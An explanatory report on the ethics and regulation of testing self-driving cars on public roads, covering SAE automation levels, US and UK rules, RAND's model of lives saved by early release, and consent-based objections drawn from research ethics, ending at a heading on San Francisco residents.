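# Testing self-driving cars on public roads: the ethics of moving fast and the rules that restrain it

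## How self-driving cars came to be tested on public roads

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to do the driver's work of watching the traffic, steering, braking and accelerating. Developers began testing these cars on American streets at the end of the 2000s, before any regulator had said how well the software must drive. By late 2026 companies were selling rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. Pedestrians, cyclists and other motorists had shared the road with these cars throughout, mostly without anyone asking them. Whether the companies acted defensibly depends partly on ethics and partly on technical and legal distinctions that the word "self-driving" tends to blur.

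### Driver assistance and automated driving

Carmakers and journalists have applied "self-driving" to two kinds of product. A driver assistance system steers and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it and remains responsible. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task within stated limits, and once its developer has fully deployed it, no human has to watch the road. The usual terms come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. It sets out six levels, of which Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving.

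| Level | SAE's name | Who drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The person, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The person, with help on either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The person, with help on both steering and speed |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The system, but a person must take over when prompted, to keep the car safe |
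| 4 | High Driving Automation | The system, within its limits, with no need of a person to keep the car safe |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The system, to any destination |

Level 2 features reached consumers in the mid-2010s and Level 3 features in 2021, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). Robotaxis are Level 4, and nobody sells a Level 5 car.

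A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can offer several levels. The level depends on the role the designers assign to the person, whatever that person actually does. In SAE's example, a motorist who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, and is neglecting the job. *Driving Automation Definitions*, on the website NewlyPossible.org, offers the public a simpler test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."

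Test cars are harder to classify. A prototype robotaxi usually carries a safety driver, whose job is to watch the system and take over when it fails. The safety driver pays close attention, as in a Level 2 car, but the company is designing the car to work without one. By SAE's rule, the prototype is an automated vehicle under test. Companies have had reason to argue otherwise, because the classification can decide whether they need a permit.

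Every automated driving system short of Level 5 also has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times its makers designed it for. The domain could be a motorway traffic jam, or a single district of Phoenix in dry weather. Anyone who claims that a system is safe has to specify its domain, because good results on wide suburban streets are weak evidence of safety in snow or on narrow lanes.

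### The steps of a test programme

In this report, "testing" means that a developer operates a vehicle to find and fix faults, and "deployment" means that it offers the vehicle or the ride to the public. Most programmes move from testing to deployment in stages.

Engineers start in simulation. They run the driving software in a virtual street scene, often rebuilt from recordings of real drives, and then change details, such as making a cyclist arrive a second earlier or hiding a child behind a parked lorry. A computer can run thousands of variations overnight without endangering anyone. But simulated pedestrians are only as realistic as the model that controls them, and engineers cannot simulate situations they have not thought of. Closed tracks let them test a real car, with its sensors and brakes, though engineers still script the events. Google's team staged hazards on a former air force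 base in California, and the University of Michigan built a mock town, Mcity, for the same purpose.

Supervised road tests come next and are the first stage to involve the public. The car drives in ordinary traffic with a safety driver on board. Whenever the driver takes over or the system switches off, the company logs a disengagement, and engineers can replay the event in simulation, change the software and send the car out again. After enough testing, the developer removes the safety driver, typically in a small area and with employees or nobody in the seats, while remote staff stand by to help. Paid service follows, often in stages. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa earlier in 2026. It carried hundreds of thousands of riders there before letting anyone with the app hail a car from 14 October, according to its announcement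 in *From the road* (2026).

The steps overlap. A company may sell rides in one city while still testing with safety drivers in another, and the paid fleet keeps supplying data for the next version of the software. A trial can therefore become a deployment without any announcement. The UK Government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) warned of trials that become "de facto deployments" when a company removes the safety driver, adds many more cars or starts to carry customers, and recommended a new safety assessment at that point.

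### Who governs what in the United States

Google's engineers began driving modified cars on California roads in 2009, with an employee behind the wheel. The company disclosed the project in October 2010, after roughly 140,000 miles. No state had a statute on automated driving until Nevada passed one in 2011. California followed in 2012.

Federal law did not prevent testing either, because the federal government and the states divide the regulation of driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for vehicles, investigates defects and oversees recalls. States license drivers, write and enforce traffic law, and set the rules on insurance. An automated driving system is part of the vehicle but also does the driver's job, so it did not fit neatly into the federal or the state role.

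The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards cover equipment such as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts, airbags and steering columns, and were written for cars with human drivers. A company that adds sensors and a computer to an ordinary car, but keeps the steering wheel and pedals, can generally still comply with them. The Congressional Research Service notes that most Level 4 deployments have taken this approach. None of the standards tests how a car behaves at a junction, which states check for human drivers, though crudely, with a road test.

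NHTSA also does not approve a new model before it goes on sale. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the federal standards, and the agency checks afterwards. NHTSA investigates when a certified vehicle appears not to comply, as it did when it opened an audit of Tesla's Cybercab, a driverless car without the usual human controls. Beyond enforcing the written standards, the agency can require a recall for a defect or an unreasonable safety risk, and it has done so for driving software. But an investigation starts after someone has noticed a problem, and it generally takes between 4 and 18 months.

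Cars without a steering wheel or pedals conflict with the standards, but their makers can petition for an exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA granted one to the delivery company Nuro in 2020 and, in July 2026, one to Zoox for a purpose-built robotaxi, as the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* records. The agency is also rewriting the standards through eight rulemakings on equipment such as wipers, lighting and mirrors. One, described in Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*, would drop the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars. These changes would make a car without pedals easier to sell, but they do not specify how well it must drive.

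That left the states to decide who may operate on their roads, though federal law bars them from setting a vehicle standard that differs from a federal one covering the same aspect of performance. The Congressional Research Service counted 43 states that had enacted some legislation on automated vehicles by February 2026. The rules differ on permits, backup drivers and whether a company may charge for rides. California requires permits, under rules it revised in April 2026, while Arizona's governor invited companies in without a permit scheme in 2015. The District of Columbia still requires a driver.

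Differences between state rules affected where Uber tested its cars. In December 2016 it put test cars on the streets of San Francisco without a California permit, arguing that a car with an attentive person at the wheel was not autonomous under state law. California revoked the cars' registrations within about a week, and Uber took its cars to Arizona. In March 2018 one of its test vehicles there struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg.

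Europe and many other places use type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle design before anyone sells it. Great Britain is adding a further stage for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle will need authorisation, which requires that it can travel autonomously "safely and legally". The government's safety principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Many of those provisions were not yet in force in early 2026, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*. These approaches differ from that of the United States more in their rules for sale than in their rules for trials. A government code of practice guided companies testing in London in 2026, before the full authorisation scheme was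 in place.

### What was missing

When road tests began, automated driving had no settled standard for how safely a vehicle must drive in the conditions it was designed for, and no settled method of showing that it did. Brakes had had both for decades, in the form of a maximum stopping distance and a procedure for measuring it. The car industry published an international standard for electronic safety, ISO 26262, in 2011, but it dealt with components that malfunction, and a self-driving car can misjudge a pedestrian even when every component is working.

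Much of this gap remains. NHTSA asked for comments on a performance-based framework for automated driving in 2020 and was still analysing them in March 2026. It had completed one of the eleven rulemakings on automated vehicles that the Congressional Research Service lists from 2018 onwards, on protecting occupants in a crash. Developers and researchers had not agreed on how to assess automated vehicles, and NHTSA was still funding research into methods that would work from early testing to full commercial use.

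In July 2026 the federal government was drafting requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, in response to a run of mishaps, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The same month, NHTSA launched a three-year, $5 million consortium with an SAE affiliate to develop performance standards. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that a consortium could not replace binding federal rules. The Eno Center for Transportation thought Congress was unlikely to pass a federal law in its current session.

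Some of the delay comes from the difficulty of deciding how safe the cars must be, rather than from slow officials. The UK Government conceded in its paper that "how safe is safe enough?" has no empirically verifiable answer. Data can show how often a car crashes, but somebody still has to decide what crash rate the public should accept and who should bear the risk while the data accumulate.

### "Move fast and break things"

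"Move fast and break things" was an internal motto at Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg explained in a 2012 letter to investors that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough." This was a reasonable way to run a website. Engineers released a change to some users, watched what happened and fixed any problems the same afternoon, and a mistake usually meant that a page failed to load. Even Facebook replaced the motto in 2014 with "move fast with stable infrastructure".

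For cars, moving fast means releasing early, learning from use and updating afterwards. Carmakers had traditionally frozen a design long before sale and saved improvements for the next model. Tesla broke with this in October 2015, when it sent out software that turned on Autopilot, its driver assistance system, in cars customers already owned. It described the software as a beta, meaning an unfinished release. Software updates have since become an ordinary way to carry out a recall. Tesla used one in December 2023, when it recalled about two million cars over Autopilot.

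"Moving fast" describes some developers better than others. In its early releases, Tesla relied on paying customers to supervise unfinished software. Google's project, which became Waymo, drove with employees on board for most of a decade and opened a driverless service to the general public only in 2020. Both developers, however, used public roads to improve their software, which exposed other road users to its flaws without giving them an easy way to opt out.

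### Driverless service in late 2026

Waymo operated in 15 US cities at the end of October 2026, with 15 more to come (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It had about 4,000 vehicles, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) gives the company's target as 20,000 by the end of 2027. In September it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, or about 357,000 a week, according to state figures in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo reports that its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, more than 90 million of them in Phoenix. That is far too much driving to call a marginal experiment, though it is less than a hundredth of one per cent of the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive each year.

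Companies reached this scale without a settled standard for how safe their cars must be, and people disagree about whether that was, and is, defensible. Some say it is, because human drivers kill so many people that getting a better driver onto the road early saves lives. Others hold that a company has no right to test a dangerous machine on people who have not agreed to take part, whatever the benefits. A third group accepts public testing if developers meet conditions that limit the risk and let outsiders check their work.

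## The case for early road use: delay also costs lives

The case for allowing self-driving cars on the road early starts with the people who die in crashes during the delay. Traffic crashes killed 35,092 people in the United States in 2015. Neath and Gordon report in *We Can't Only Enforce Our Way Out of a Deadly Traffic Crisis* that deaths reached nearly 43,000 in 2021, a 16-year high and more than 100 a day. If automated cars would crash less often than people do, a regulator who keeps them off the road for ten years is choosing to let some people die, though no one can identify them.

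The policy research organisation RAND has done the most to develop this argument. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) presented an early version, describing the demand for flawless machines as "the perfect being the enemy of the good". Nidhi Kalra, who directed RAND's San Francisco office, made the argument to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017). She testified that human error causes more than 90 per cent of crashes. Alcohol plays a part in 29 per cent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 per cent and fatigue in 2.5 per cent. Software does not drink or get tired, and it can monitor all sides of the car at once.

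These percentages do not show how many deaths automation would prevent. Kalra noted that one crash can involve several of these factors, and that a factor can be present without causing the crash. Software also makes its own mistakes. *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says* (Said, 2017) quotes Harvey Rosenfield, the founder of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, calling it a fallacy to treat machines as infallible.

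Delay has harms besides crashes. Kalra's later testimony, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits* (2017), noted that only 65 per cent of Americans with disabilities drive, compared with 88 per cent of those without. Many older people must choose between driving at growing risk and staying at home. Automated cars could help both groups if rides are affordable and available where they live.

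### Learning by driving

Supporters of early use also argue that waiting slows the technology's improvement. A developer can use one car's mistake to correct the software in every car it runs, whereas usually only the person at the wheel learns from a human mistake. Kalra cited the improvement in Google's test fleet, whose cars disengaged about once every 600 miles in the last quarter of 2014 and once every 2,800 miles a year later. Kalra added that disengagements are a poor measure of safety, because test drivers may differ in how much risk they accept before taking over.

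On this view, simulation and test tracks cannot replace road experience because the events that matter most are rare and odd, such as a mattress sliding off a lorry or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and engineers often learn of them only by testing on the road. Kalra contrasted self-driving cars with airbags, which engineers can test well in a laboratory because they can specify the temperatures and impacts an airbag must handle.

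Kalra compared early automated cars to teenage drivers. States license teenagers before they drive well because they need practice to improve, and states limit the danger with minimum ages and learner's permits. By the same reasoning, a rule that allows only nearly perfect cars on the road could prevent anyone from ever building one. Kalra acknowledged an argument for releasing cars somewhat worse than the average driver, if early use made them improve fast enough.

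The comparison with teenagers has limits. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, observes that young drivers make up a small part of traffic and mature within a few years. He then considers a city where a large share of the cars drive like 18-year-olds. Its roads could become more dangerous for a long time, with no single fault for a regulator to find and fix.

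### The RAND model

In November 2017 Kalra and a RAND colleague, David Groves, published *The Enemy of Good*, a report estimating how many lives could be lost by waiting. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) documents their method. The model does not predict its inputs, so the user chooses them. The user first describes a future without automated cars by setting how fast total driving grows and how much safer human-driven cars become. The user then adds automated cars and sets when they arrive, how widely and quickly they spread, and whether they lead people to travel more. The user also sets how safe the cars are at launch, how that changes over time, and whether cars already on the road can receive the improvements. The model calculates yearly deaths in both futures, and the difference is the number of lives saved or lost.

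Kalra and Groves compared three policies across 500 scenarios. One let companies sell automated cars once the cars were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, and the other two required the cars to be 75 or 90 per cent safer. The 10 per cent policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions over 15 years, and in all of them over 30 years. In many cases the long-term difference exceeded half a million lives, according to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017).

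RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates the result with two scenarios. In the first, consumers can buy automated cars in 2020, when the cars are 10 per cent safer than the average driver. The cars become about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and account for 80 per cent of miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved about 1.1 million lives. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, reaching 80 per cent of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 the cars have saved only 580,000 lives.

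### What produces the gap

In its simplest form, the calculation for each year is:

lives saved = deaths expected without automation × automated cars' share of miles × reduction in deaths per mile

A simple calculation comes close to RAND's totals. It assumes that 50,000 people a year would die without automation, which is above the present toll because RAND's two scenarios assume that travel will grow. It also assumes that adoption and safety both rise linearly. Under these assumptions, releasing the cars in 2020 would save about 1.05 million lives by 2070, and releasing them in 2040 would save about 540,000. The figures below come from this calculation, not from RAND, and show how much each assumption matters when it alone is changed.

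| Release | Change to the assumptions | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 1,050,000 |
| 2020 | Cars start 10 per cent *more* dangerous than the average driver | 1,040,000 |
| 2020 | Cars never become more than 10 per cent safer | 120,000 |
| 2040 | None | 540,000 |
| 2040 | Adoption reaches 80 per cent of miles in 15 years instead of 30 | 810,000 |
| 2035 | Cars become 90 per cent safer by then without public sale | 720,000 |

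Safety at launch hardly affects the total number of lives saved, because few people own the cars in the early years. Only about 70,000 of the 1.05 million lives are saved before 2035. Most of the benefit comes later, when the cars are very safe and the early release has put many of them on the road. Americans replace their cars slowly, so a late start leads to more deaths for decades.

The case for early release therefore depends heavily on the cars continuing to improve. If they stayed 10 per cent safer than people, waiting for much better cars would save more than four times as many lives. With these numbers, the two policies save the same number of lives if the cars released in 2020 level off at about 46 per cent safer than people. Since safety at launch has so little effect on the total, the same arithmetic could justify selling cars that are worse than human drivers, as long as they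 improved quickly. Anyone who objects to that needs a reason other than the total number of deaths.

### From selling safer cars to testing unproven ones

*The Enemy of Good* concerns the sale of cars that are already safer than the average driver. When developers began testing on public roads, they did not know whether their cars were that safe, and showing it from road data alone would have taken hundreds of millions of miles. Kalra acknowledged the problem when Said asked how regulators would recognise a safe enough car: "No one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety."

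Supporters can extend the argument to testing. Developers have to test less safe cars before they can sell safer ones, and a few hundred test cars put far fewer people at risk than a mass-market product would. If the tests bring a life-saving technology forward by even a year, the expected benefit could be very large. But this argument also assumes that the developer keeps the risk of its tests low and that it could not learn the same things in a less dangerous way. The RAND model supports neither assumption. Kalra did not propose unrestricted testing, and in the later testimony recommended low-risk pilot projects in constrained environments and a small number of exempted vehicles at first, with more to follow once those had proved safe.

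Developers had at least one less dangerous way to learn. Tesla announced in 2016 that its cars would run self-driving software in "shadow mode", in which a person drives while the software computes what it would have done. Engineers can then look for cases where the software's choice differs from the driver's. Kalra thought this could produce evidence in weeks or months without putting the public at undue risk, but nobody had validated the method, and it suited only companies with large fleets already on the road. Because the software never acts on its choices, shadow mode also cannot show how other drivers would have responded to them.

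The model's results also depend on how closely learning is tied to wide use. The policies had roughly equal results only where the cars improved rapidly without widespread deployment, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible. Groves told Mozes (2017), in *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives*, that nearly perfect cars "may be extremely difficult to achieve without widespread deployment". Waymo's history gives some reason to doubt this, because the company reports fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers after using only a few thousand vehicles. If that record holds up, a developer can pass the 10 per cent mark by a wide margin with a small fleet, at least in selected cities. However, Waymo still needed public roads, and snow and country lanes may require much more driving. Its experience therefore supports limited road use better than mass sale.

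### Who benefits, and how much people drive

The history of airbags, which Kalra described to Congress, partly supports early use. Manufacturers had reasonably mature airbags by the early 1970s, but federal law did not require them in all new cars until the 1999 model year. In the meantime, thousands of people may have died whom airbags could have saved.

The same history shows that forecasts of lives saved can be far too high. In 1977 NHTSA expected airbags to save about 9,000 lives a year. It later counted 8,369 lives saved in total between 1987 and 2001. The number was lower partly because far more people had started wearing seat belts. The agency also found that airbags had killed 291 people between 1990 and July 2008. Early designs inflated with enough force to protect an adult man without a seat belt, and that force was dangerous to children, small women and older people.

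A net saving of lives can hide this kind of transfer. Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill their well-off passengers but triple the risk to poorer pedestrians. Overall deaths could fall, but the pedestrians would still have a serious complaint. Koopman accepts that automated cars need not be perfect and that they should be no more dangerous overall than human drivers, but he treats overall safety as one requirement among several.

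Cheap automated travel could also lead people to drive more. If a car is 10 per cent safer per mile and its owner travels 12 per cent further, expected deaths rise slightly. The RAND model has an input for extra travel, but the effect matters most when cars are allowed on the road while only slightly safer than human drivers. A car that is 90 per cent safer could travel several times as far and still save lives.

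### Backlash

Kalra thought the right threshold for selling automated cars probably lay somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. A crash involving even a relatively safe automated car could "grind the industry to a halt", Kalra said in RAND's account of the research, and this might cause the greatest loss of life over time. Groves warned in Said's article that the public might put the technology "on ice for 20 years". The delay in RAND's worked comparison is also 20 years, so a premature launch could lead to as many deaths as an excessively strict rule.

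The death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018 was a partial test of this prediction. The Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment* reports that commercialisation slowed afterwards. But the delay was far shorter than 20 years, since Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. Engineers were also finding the problem harder than they had expected, so it is difficult to say how much of the delay public reaction caused. Developers who believe that early road use saves lives still have a reason to be careful, because a backlash against one reckless company can delay all of them.

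### The forecasts and what happened

Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety offices, told Mozes the RAND analysis was "deeply speculative". Martin expected conventional and automated cars to share the roads for decades, and thought it too early to generalise about when the more advanced cars would become common.

Events so far support Martin's caution about timing. RAND's example assumed a car would go on sale in 2020, but no such car did. Ford and BMW aimed to launch fully automated cars in about 2021, and neither succeeded. With linear growth, the 2020 release in RAND's example would have given automated cars about 12 per cent of American driving by 2026. Adoption usually starts more slowly than that, but Waymo's driverless miles are still a tiny fraction of the national total.

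This suggests that strict regulators were not the main cause of delay, though it does not refute the model, which took its dates as inputs. No federal rule required near-perfection, and Arizona had welcomed test cars since 2015. Lives were lost to slow progress mostly because the engineering was hard, and looser rules would have saved those lives only by speeding up the engineering.

RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of the delivery company Nuro and had earlier been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. It stated that neither Kalra's spouse nor those companies had influenced the report. The report was peer reviewed, and RAND funded it with gifts from its supporters and its own operating income. The connection is a reason to examine the choice of scenarios closely. It matters less for the arithmetic, because readers can change the main assumptions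 in an interactive version that RAND published.

### If saving lives is the reason

In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017), two philosophers at Monash University in Australia, accept that automated cars will probably save lives. They argue that it is unethical to sell the cars while they are no safer than human drivers, and that it should be illegal for a human to drive once the cars are safer for other people.

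The argument is that people may have a right to risk their own lives, but have a much weaker right to endanger others. Society tolerates the danger of ordinary driving because people need to travel, but not the added danger of drunk driving, which doesn't help anyone get where they are going. On this view, a person who drives when a safer automated car is available becomes "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot", because they also add unnecessary danger.

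Sparrow and Howard expect lawsuits to push the law toward banning human driving. An injured pedestrian might sue a driver who had switched off a safer automated system, or a manufacturer that had made manual control possible. They concede that a sudden ban is politically unlikely, since people keep their cars for about a decade and some enjoy driving. A law might instead require new cars to be self-driving, or forbid people from taking manual control of cars that can drive themselves.

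Their argument also shows that "safer than the average driver" is ambiguous. A small minority of young or reckless drivers causes most fatal crashes. Suppose that 90 drivers out of 100 each have a risk of 0.5 and the other ten each have a risk of 5.5, so the average is 1. A car with a risk of 0.9 is safer than the average but more dangerous than 90 of the 100 drivers. Replacing all the drivers with such cars would reduce deaths by a tenth, but it would put the 90 safer drivers in a car that drives worse than they do. Someone who judges policies by their total consequences would accept this, while a person who thinks that everyone has a claim not to be sacrificed for others might insist on a car that is safer than most drivers, or even the best. Sparrow and Howard expect engineers to close the gap quickly, and think governments should in any case judge public health policies by their total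 consequences. Monash University (2018) later submitted the paper to Australia's National Transport Commission, which was consulting on safety rules for automated vehicles.

The deepest disagreement with the RAND argument is over whether to count the lives that future cars will save. The case for early learning counts them, while Sparrow and Howard judge a car on sale by the danger it poses now. A pedestrian killed by a car that drove worse than a human gains nothing from the improved version. A company that defends itself by pointing to human error therefore has to show that its present car does better than the drivers it replaces, not only that a future one will. However, Sparrow and Howard's rule is about sale, so it does not by itself forbid a closely supervised test.

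### Competition with other countries

American companies and officials also appeal to the national interest. Farrah (2023), speaking for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, told a House hearing on economic competition with China that the United States led the world in developing and deploying automated vehicles, and linked this lead to fewer crashes, better transport for people who cannot drive, and access to jobs. Farrah (2025) made a similar case at a House hearing on NHTSA and said automated vehicles had become "commonplace". In April 2025 the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, presented a new federal framework for automated vehicles as part of a race with China.

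The reasoning is that the technology will arrive whatever one country does, so a country that delays will import cars and software it could have exported, and will have less influence over international standards. This is a reason for a government to fund research, write rules promptly and avoid pointless paperwork. It is little help in deciding how much risk a test car should be allowed to pose, because a pedestrian in Phoenix faces the same risk whether or not a company in Shenzhen is ahead.

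Weak safety rules can also hurt exports. Koopman (2023) told a House subcommittee that poor driver monitoring and badly designed controls put some American-made vehicles at a disadvantage in overseas markets. That testimony was about partially automated cars, but robotaxi makers face a similar obstacle wherever regulators must approve a design before it can be sold.

Early aviation is a precedent for combining strict rules with rapid growth. Kalra told Congress that in the 1920s the US Air Mail Service, which had a strict government safety programme for its pilots and aircraft, suffered one death per 789,000 miles, while commercial aviation suffered one per 13,500. The difference helped persuade the commercial airlines to ask for federal regulation, and Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926.

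## The case against testing on people who have not agreed

Supporters of early road use count the lives that better cars may save. Other people object on behalf of those who walk, cycle and drive beside the test cars today. Nobody asked them whether they wanted to help a company find the faults in its software. According to this objection, the company wrongs them even if its tests eventually save lives, and even if the car never touches them. The argument runs as follows:

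1. A company that tests an unfinished driving system on a public road is doing research.
2. The research exposes people near the car to a risk of injury or death.
3. Those people have not agreed to take part, often do not know about the test, and cannot withdraw without giving up the use of the street.
4. The company gains first, because it acquires knowledge that it can keep secret and later sell.
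5. Researchers must not put people at risk for their own gain without those people's agreement, unless they have some special justification.
6. A company that tests on public roads without such a justification therefore acts wrongly.

Defenders of testing do not seriously claim that bystanders have agreed, but argue that the ethics of medical research do not apply to roads, or that something other than consent, such as a government permit, can justify the risk.

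### The Belmont principles

Modern American research ethics grew out of scandals. The best known is the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades and misled them about it. A national commission responded in 1979 with the Belmont Report, which set out three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. *Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024) applies these principles to road tests.

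Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, so they should enter research voluntarily and with adequate information. A passenger in a test car can give this consent, because the company can explain the risks before the ride. But the company cannot ask every pedestrian and driver the car might meet for their consent. Goedicke and colleagues accept that individual consent is not feasible on a public street, and look for a substitute.

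Beneficence means keeping risks as low as possible and going ahead only if the expected benefits outweigh the harms. RAND's forecasts of lives saved are relevant to the second requirement. Goedicke and colleagues point to a problem with keeping risks low when many companies test at once. A confusing junction is dangerous for every developer's car, so if the first company to discover the danger keeps quiet about it, the others will send in their own cars and expose the public to it again.

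Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. People near the test routes carry the risk, while the company gets most of the knowledge. University scientists reduce this kind of imbalance by publishing what they learn, but car companies guard their data because they compete on it. Everyone may one day benefit from safer roads, but until then the public "bears only risk", as Goedicke and colleagues put it.

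If a series of tests is likely to save thousands of lives, the principle of beneficence strongly supports it, but the people on the street still have not agreed to it. RAND's argument is based on total deaths, so it does not answer the complaints about consent and fairness.

### Why the research rules do not bind car companies

Federal agencies turned the Belmont principles into regulation in 1991, in a policy called the Common Rule. Twenty agencies and departments, including the Department of Transportation, apply it to research they conduct or fund. Most road testing is privately funded, so the rule does not cover it, regardless of how dangerous the tests are.

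Even if the testing were federally funded, lawyers could dispute whether the rule applied. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". Goedicke and colleagues think road testing fits, and cite an Uber engineer who likened the company's cars to "a science experiment". But a company that is fixing its own software, and plans to keep the results secret, could reply that it isn't trying to produce such knowledge. It is also unclear whether a pedestrian would count as a "human subject", since the engineers are mainly studying the car. Goedicke and colleagues leave that question open, but argue that a research programme that endangers people raises the same ethical issues whether or not those people are its subjects.

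University scientists face strict rules, while companies doing similar things in public face almost none. Mollen (2025) examines this gap in *Prototype Ethics*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology. The thesis covers cases ranging from self-driving cars to policing software and experiments on social media users, and Mollen finds no morally important difference that would justify the gap.

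### No way to opt out

Volunteers in a laboratory study can normally leave. Mollen and Michael Klenk use an idea they call coupling to explain why bystanders to a road test cannot. Before the test begins, a person can use the street without taking part in any research. Once the company puts its test cars on the street, that person must either use the street and be part of the test, or avoid both.

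A critic could reply that such packages are common. Drivers must pay to use a toll road, for example, and few people think this violates anyone's rights. Mollen and Klenk answer that drivers know about the toll, and that nobody loses a free option when a road is built as a toll road. They concede that converting a free road into a toll road raises some of the same questions as a road test.

How much the loss matters depends on what people must give up to avoid an experiment and what they must accept if they don't. Having to join an experiment to visit one shop is a minor nuisance, but people can hardly avoid the street they live on. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because people cannot avoid a test they have not heard of. Mollen notes that residents of Tempe, Arizona, received no notice of the Uber tests that led to Elaine Herzberg's death, although the press had reported the cars' arrival.

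Notices would help, but ordinary research ethics would still be unworkable on a road because the researchers do not know whom their experiment will affect. Mollen calls this the "identification problem". A company can't seek consent from people it cannot identify. Nor can it easily let them withdraw, tell them afterwards what happened, give extra protection to the especially vulnerable, or check that each person's expected benefit exceeds their risk. The problem is smaller where the researcher controls access. Facebook, for example, can tell which users are in an experiment. Uber could not have known in advance who would cross a four-lane road in Tempe on a Sunday night.

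This confirms that bystanders have not agreed, but it also means that a strict consent requirement would end road testing, however careful the company. Mollen does not favour that, because some lessons are hard to learn off public roads. Mollen instead calls for a new set of research ethics for technology tested in public. Ibo van de Poel, also at Delft, has drawn up a list of conditions for such experiments.

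### What developers could borrow from medicine

*Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) compares testing self-driving cars with testing vaccines. Even at the height of the Covid-19 pandemic, when delay was causing deaths every day, governments did not release vaccines to everyone and test their safety afterwards. Millar and Heppner ask why people accept something close to this for cars, and propose three principles from medical research.

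- **Informed consent.** Developers should tell people that they are part of an experiment, explain its purpose and risks, and give them a meaningful chance to opt out.
- **Standard of care.** Medical researchers may not normally withhold an effective existing treatment in order to test a new one. Car developers should likewise leave proven safety features in place.
- **Adverse event reporting.** Developers should report harms publicly, as drug companies report serious side effects. The industry could also agree on a level of harm at which testing must stop.

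The identification problem applies directly to the first of these. A company could put signs on its cars and publish its routes, but this would inform people without giving them much choice.

The standard of care is easier to apply because a developer can follow it without identifying any bystanders, and it benefits everyone near the car. Uber's test car was a Volvo with automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled while its own software was driving. Uber said this was to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. Two systems that both control the brakes can interfere with each other, so Uber had an engineering reason, but disabling the Volvo system removed a working safeguard for people on the street. An insurance industry researcher thought the Volvo system might have prevented Herzberg's death.

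Vaccines, like self-driving cars, have to be tested on people before their developers know they are safe, but the comparison is imperfect. Vaccine trials can start with a small number of volunteers, whereas a car tested on public roads exposes people nearby who have not agreed to take part, even if everyone inside it has volunteered. Millar and Heppner do not call for randomised trials or heavy testing requirements before release, and they leave open whether their principles should be law or industry practice.

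In *Self-driving cars*, Handel and Johnson (2015) proposed copying the institutions of medical research as well as its principles. They wanted the law to require each self-driving car company to have a review board like those that approve studies in hospitals. The board would include company representatives, members of the public, lawyers, government officials and ethicists. Handel and Johnson were mainly concerned with how engineers program a car to behave when a crash is unavoidable, for example whether it should swerve onto an empty pavement to avoid a child. They worried that a programmer on a deadline, or a lawyer trying to limit liability, might make such decisions alone.

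Such a board could also have asked Uber why it had switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking. But it would need the power to stop a test and enough independence to use that power. A board attached to the company that includes company representatives might lack both.

### What San Francisco residents told the regulator

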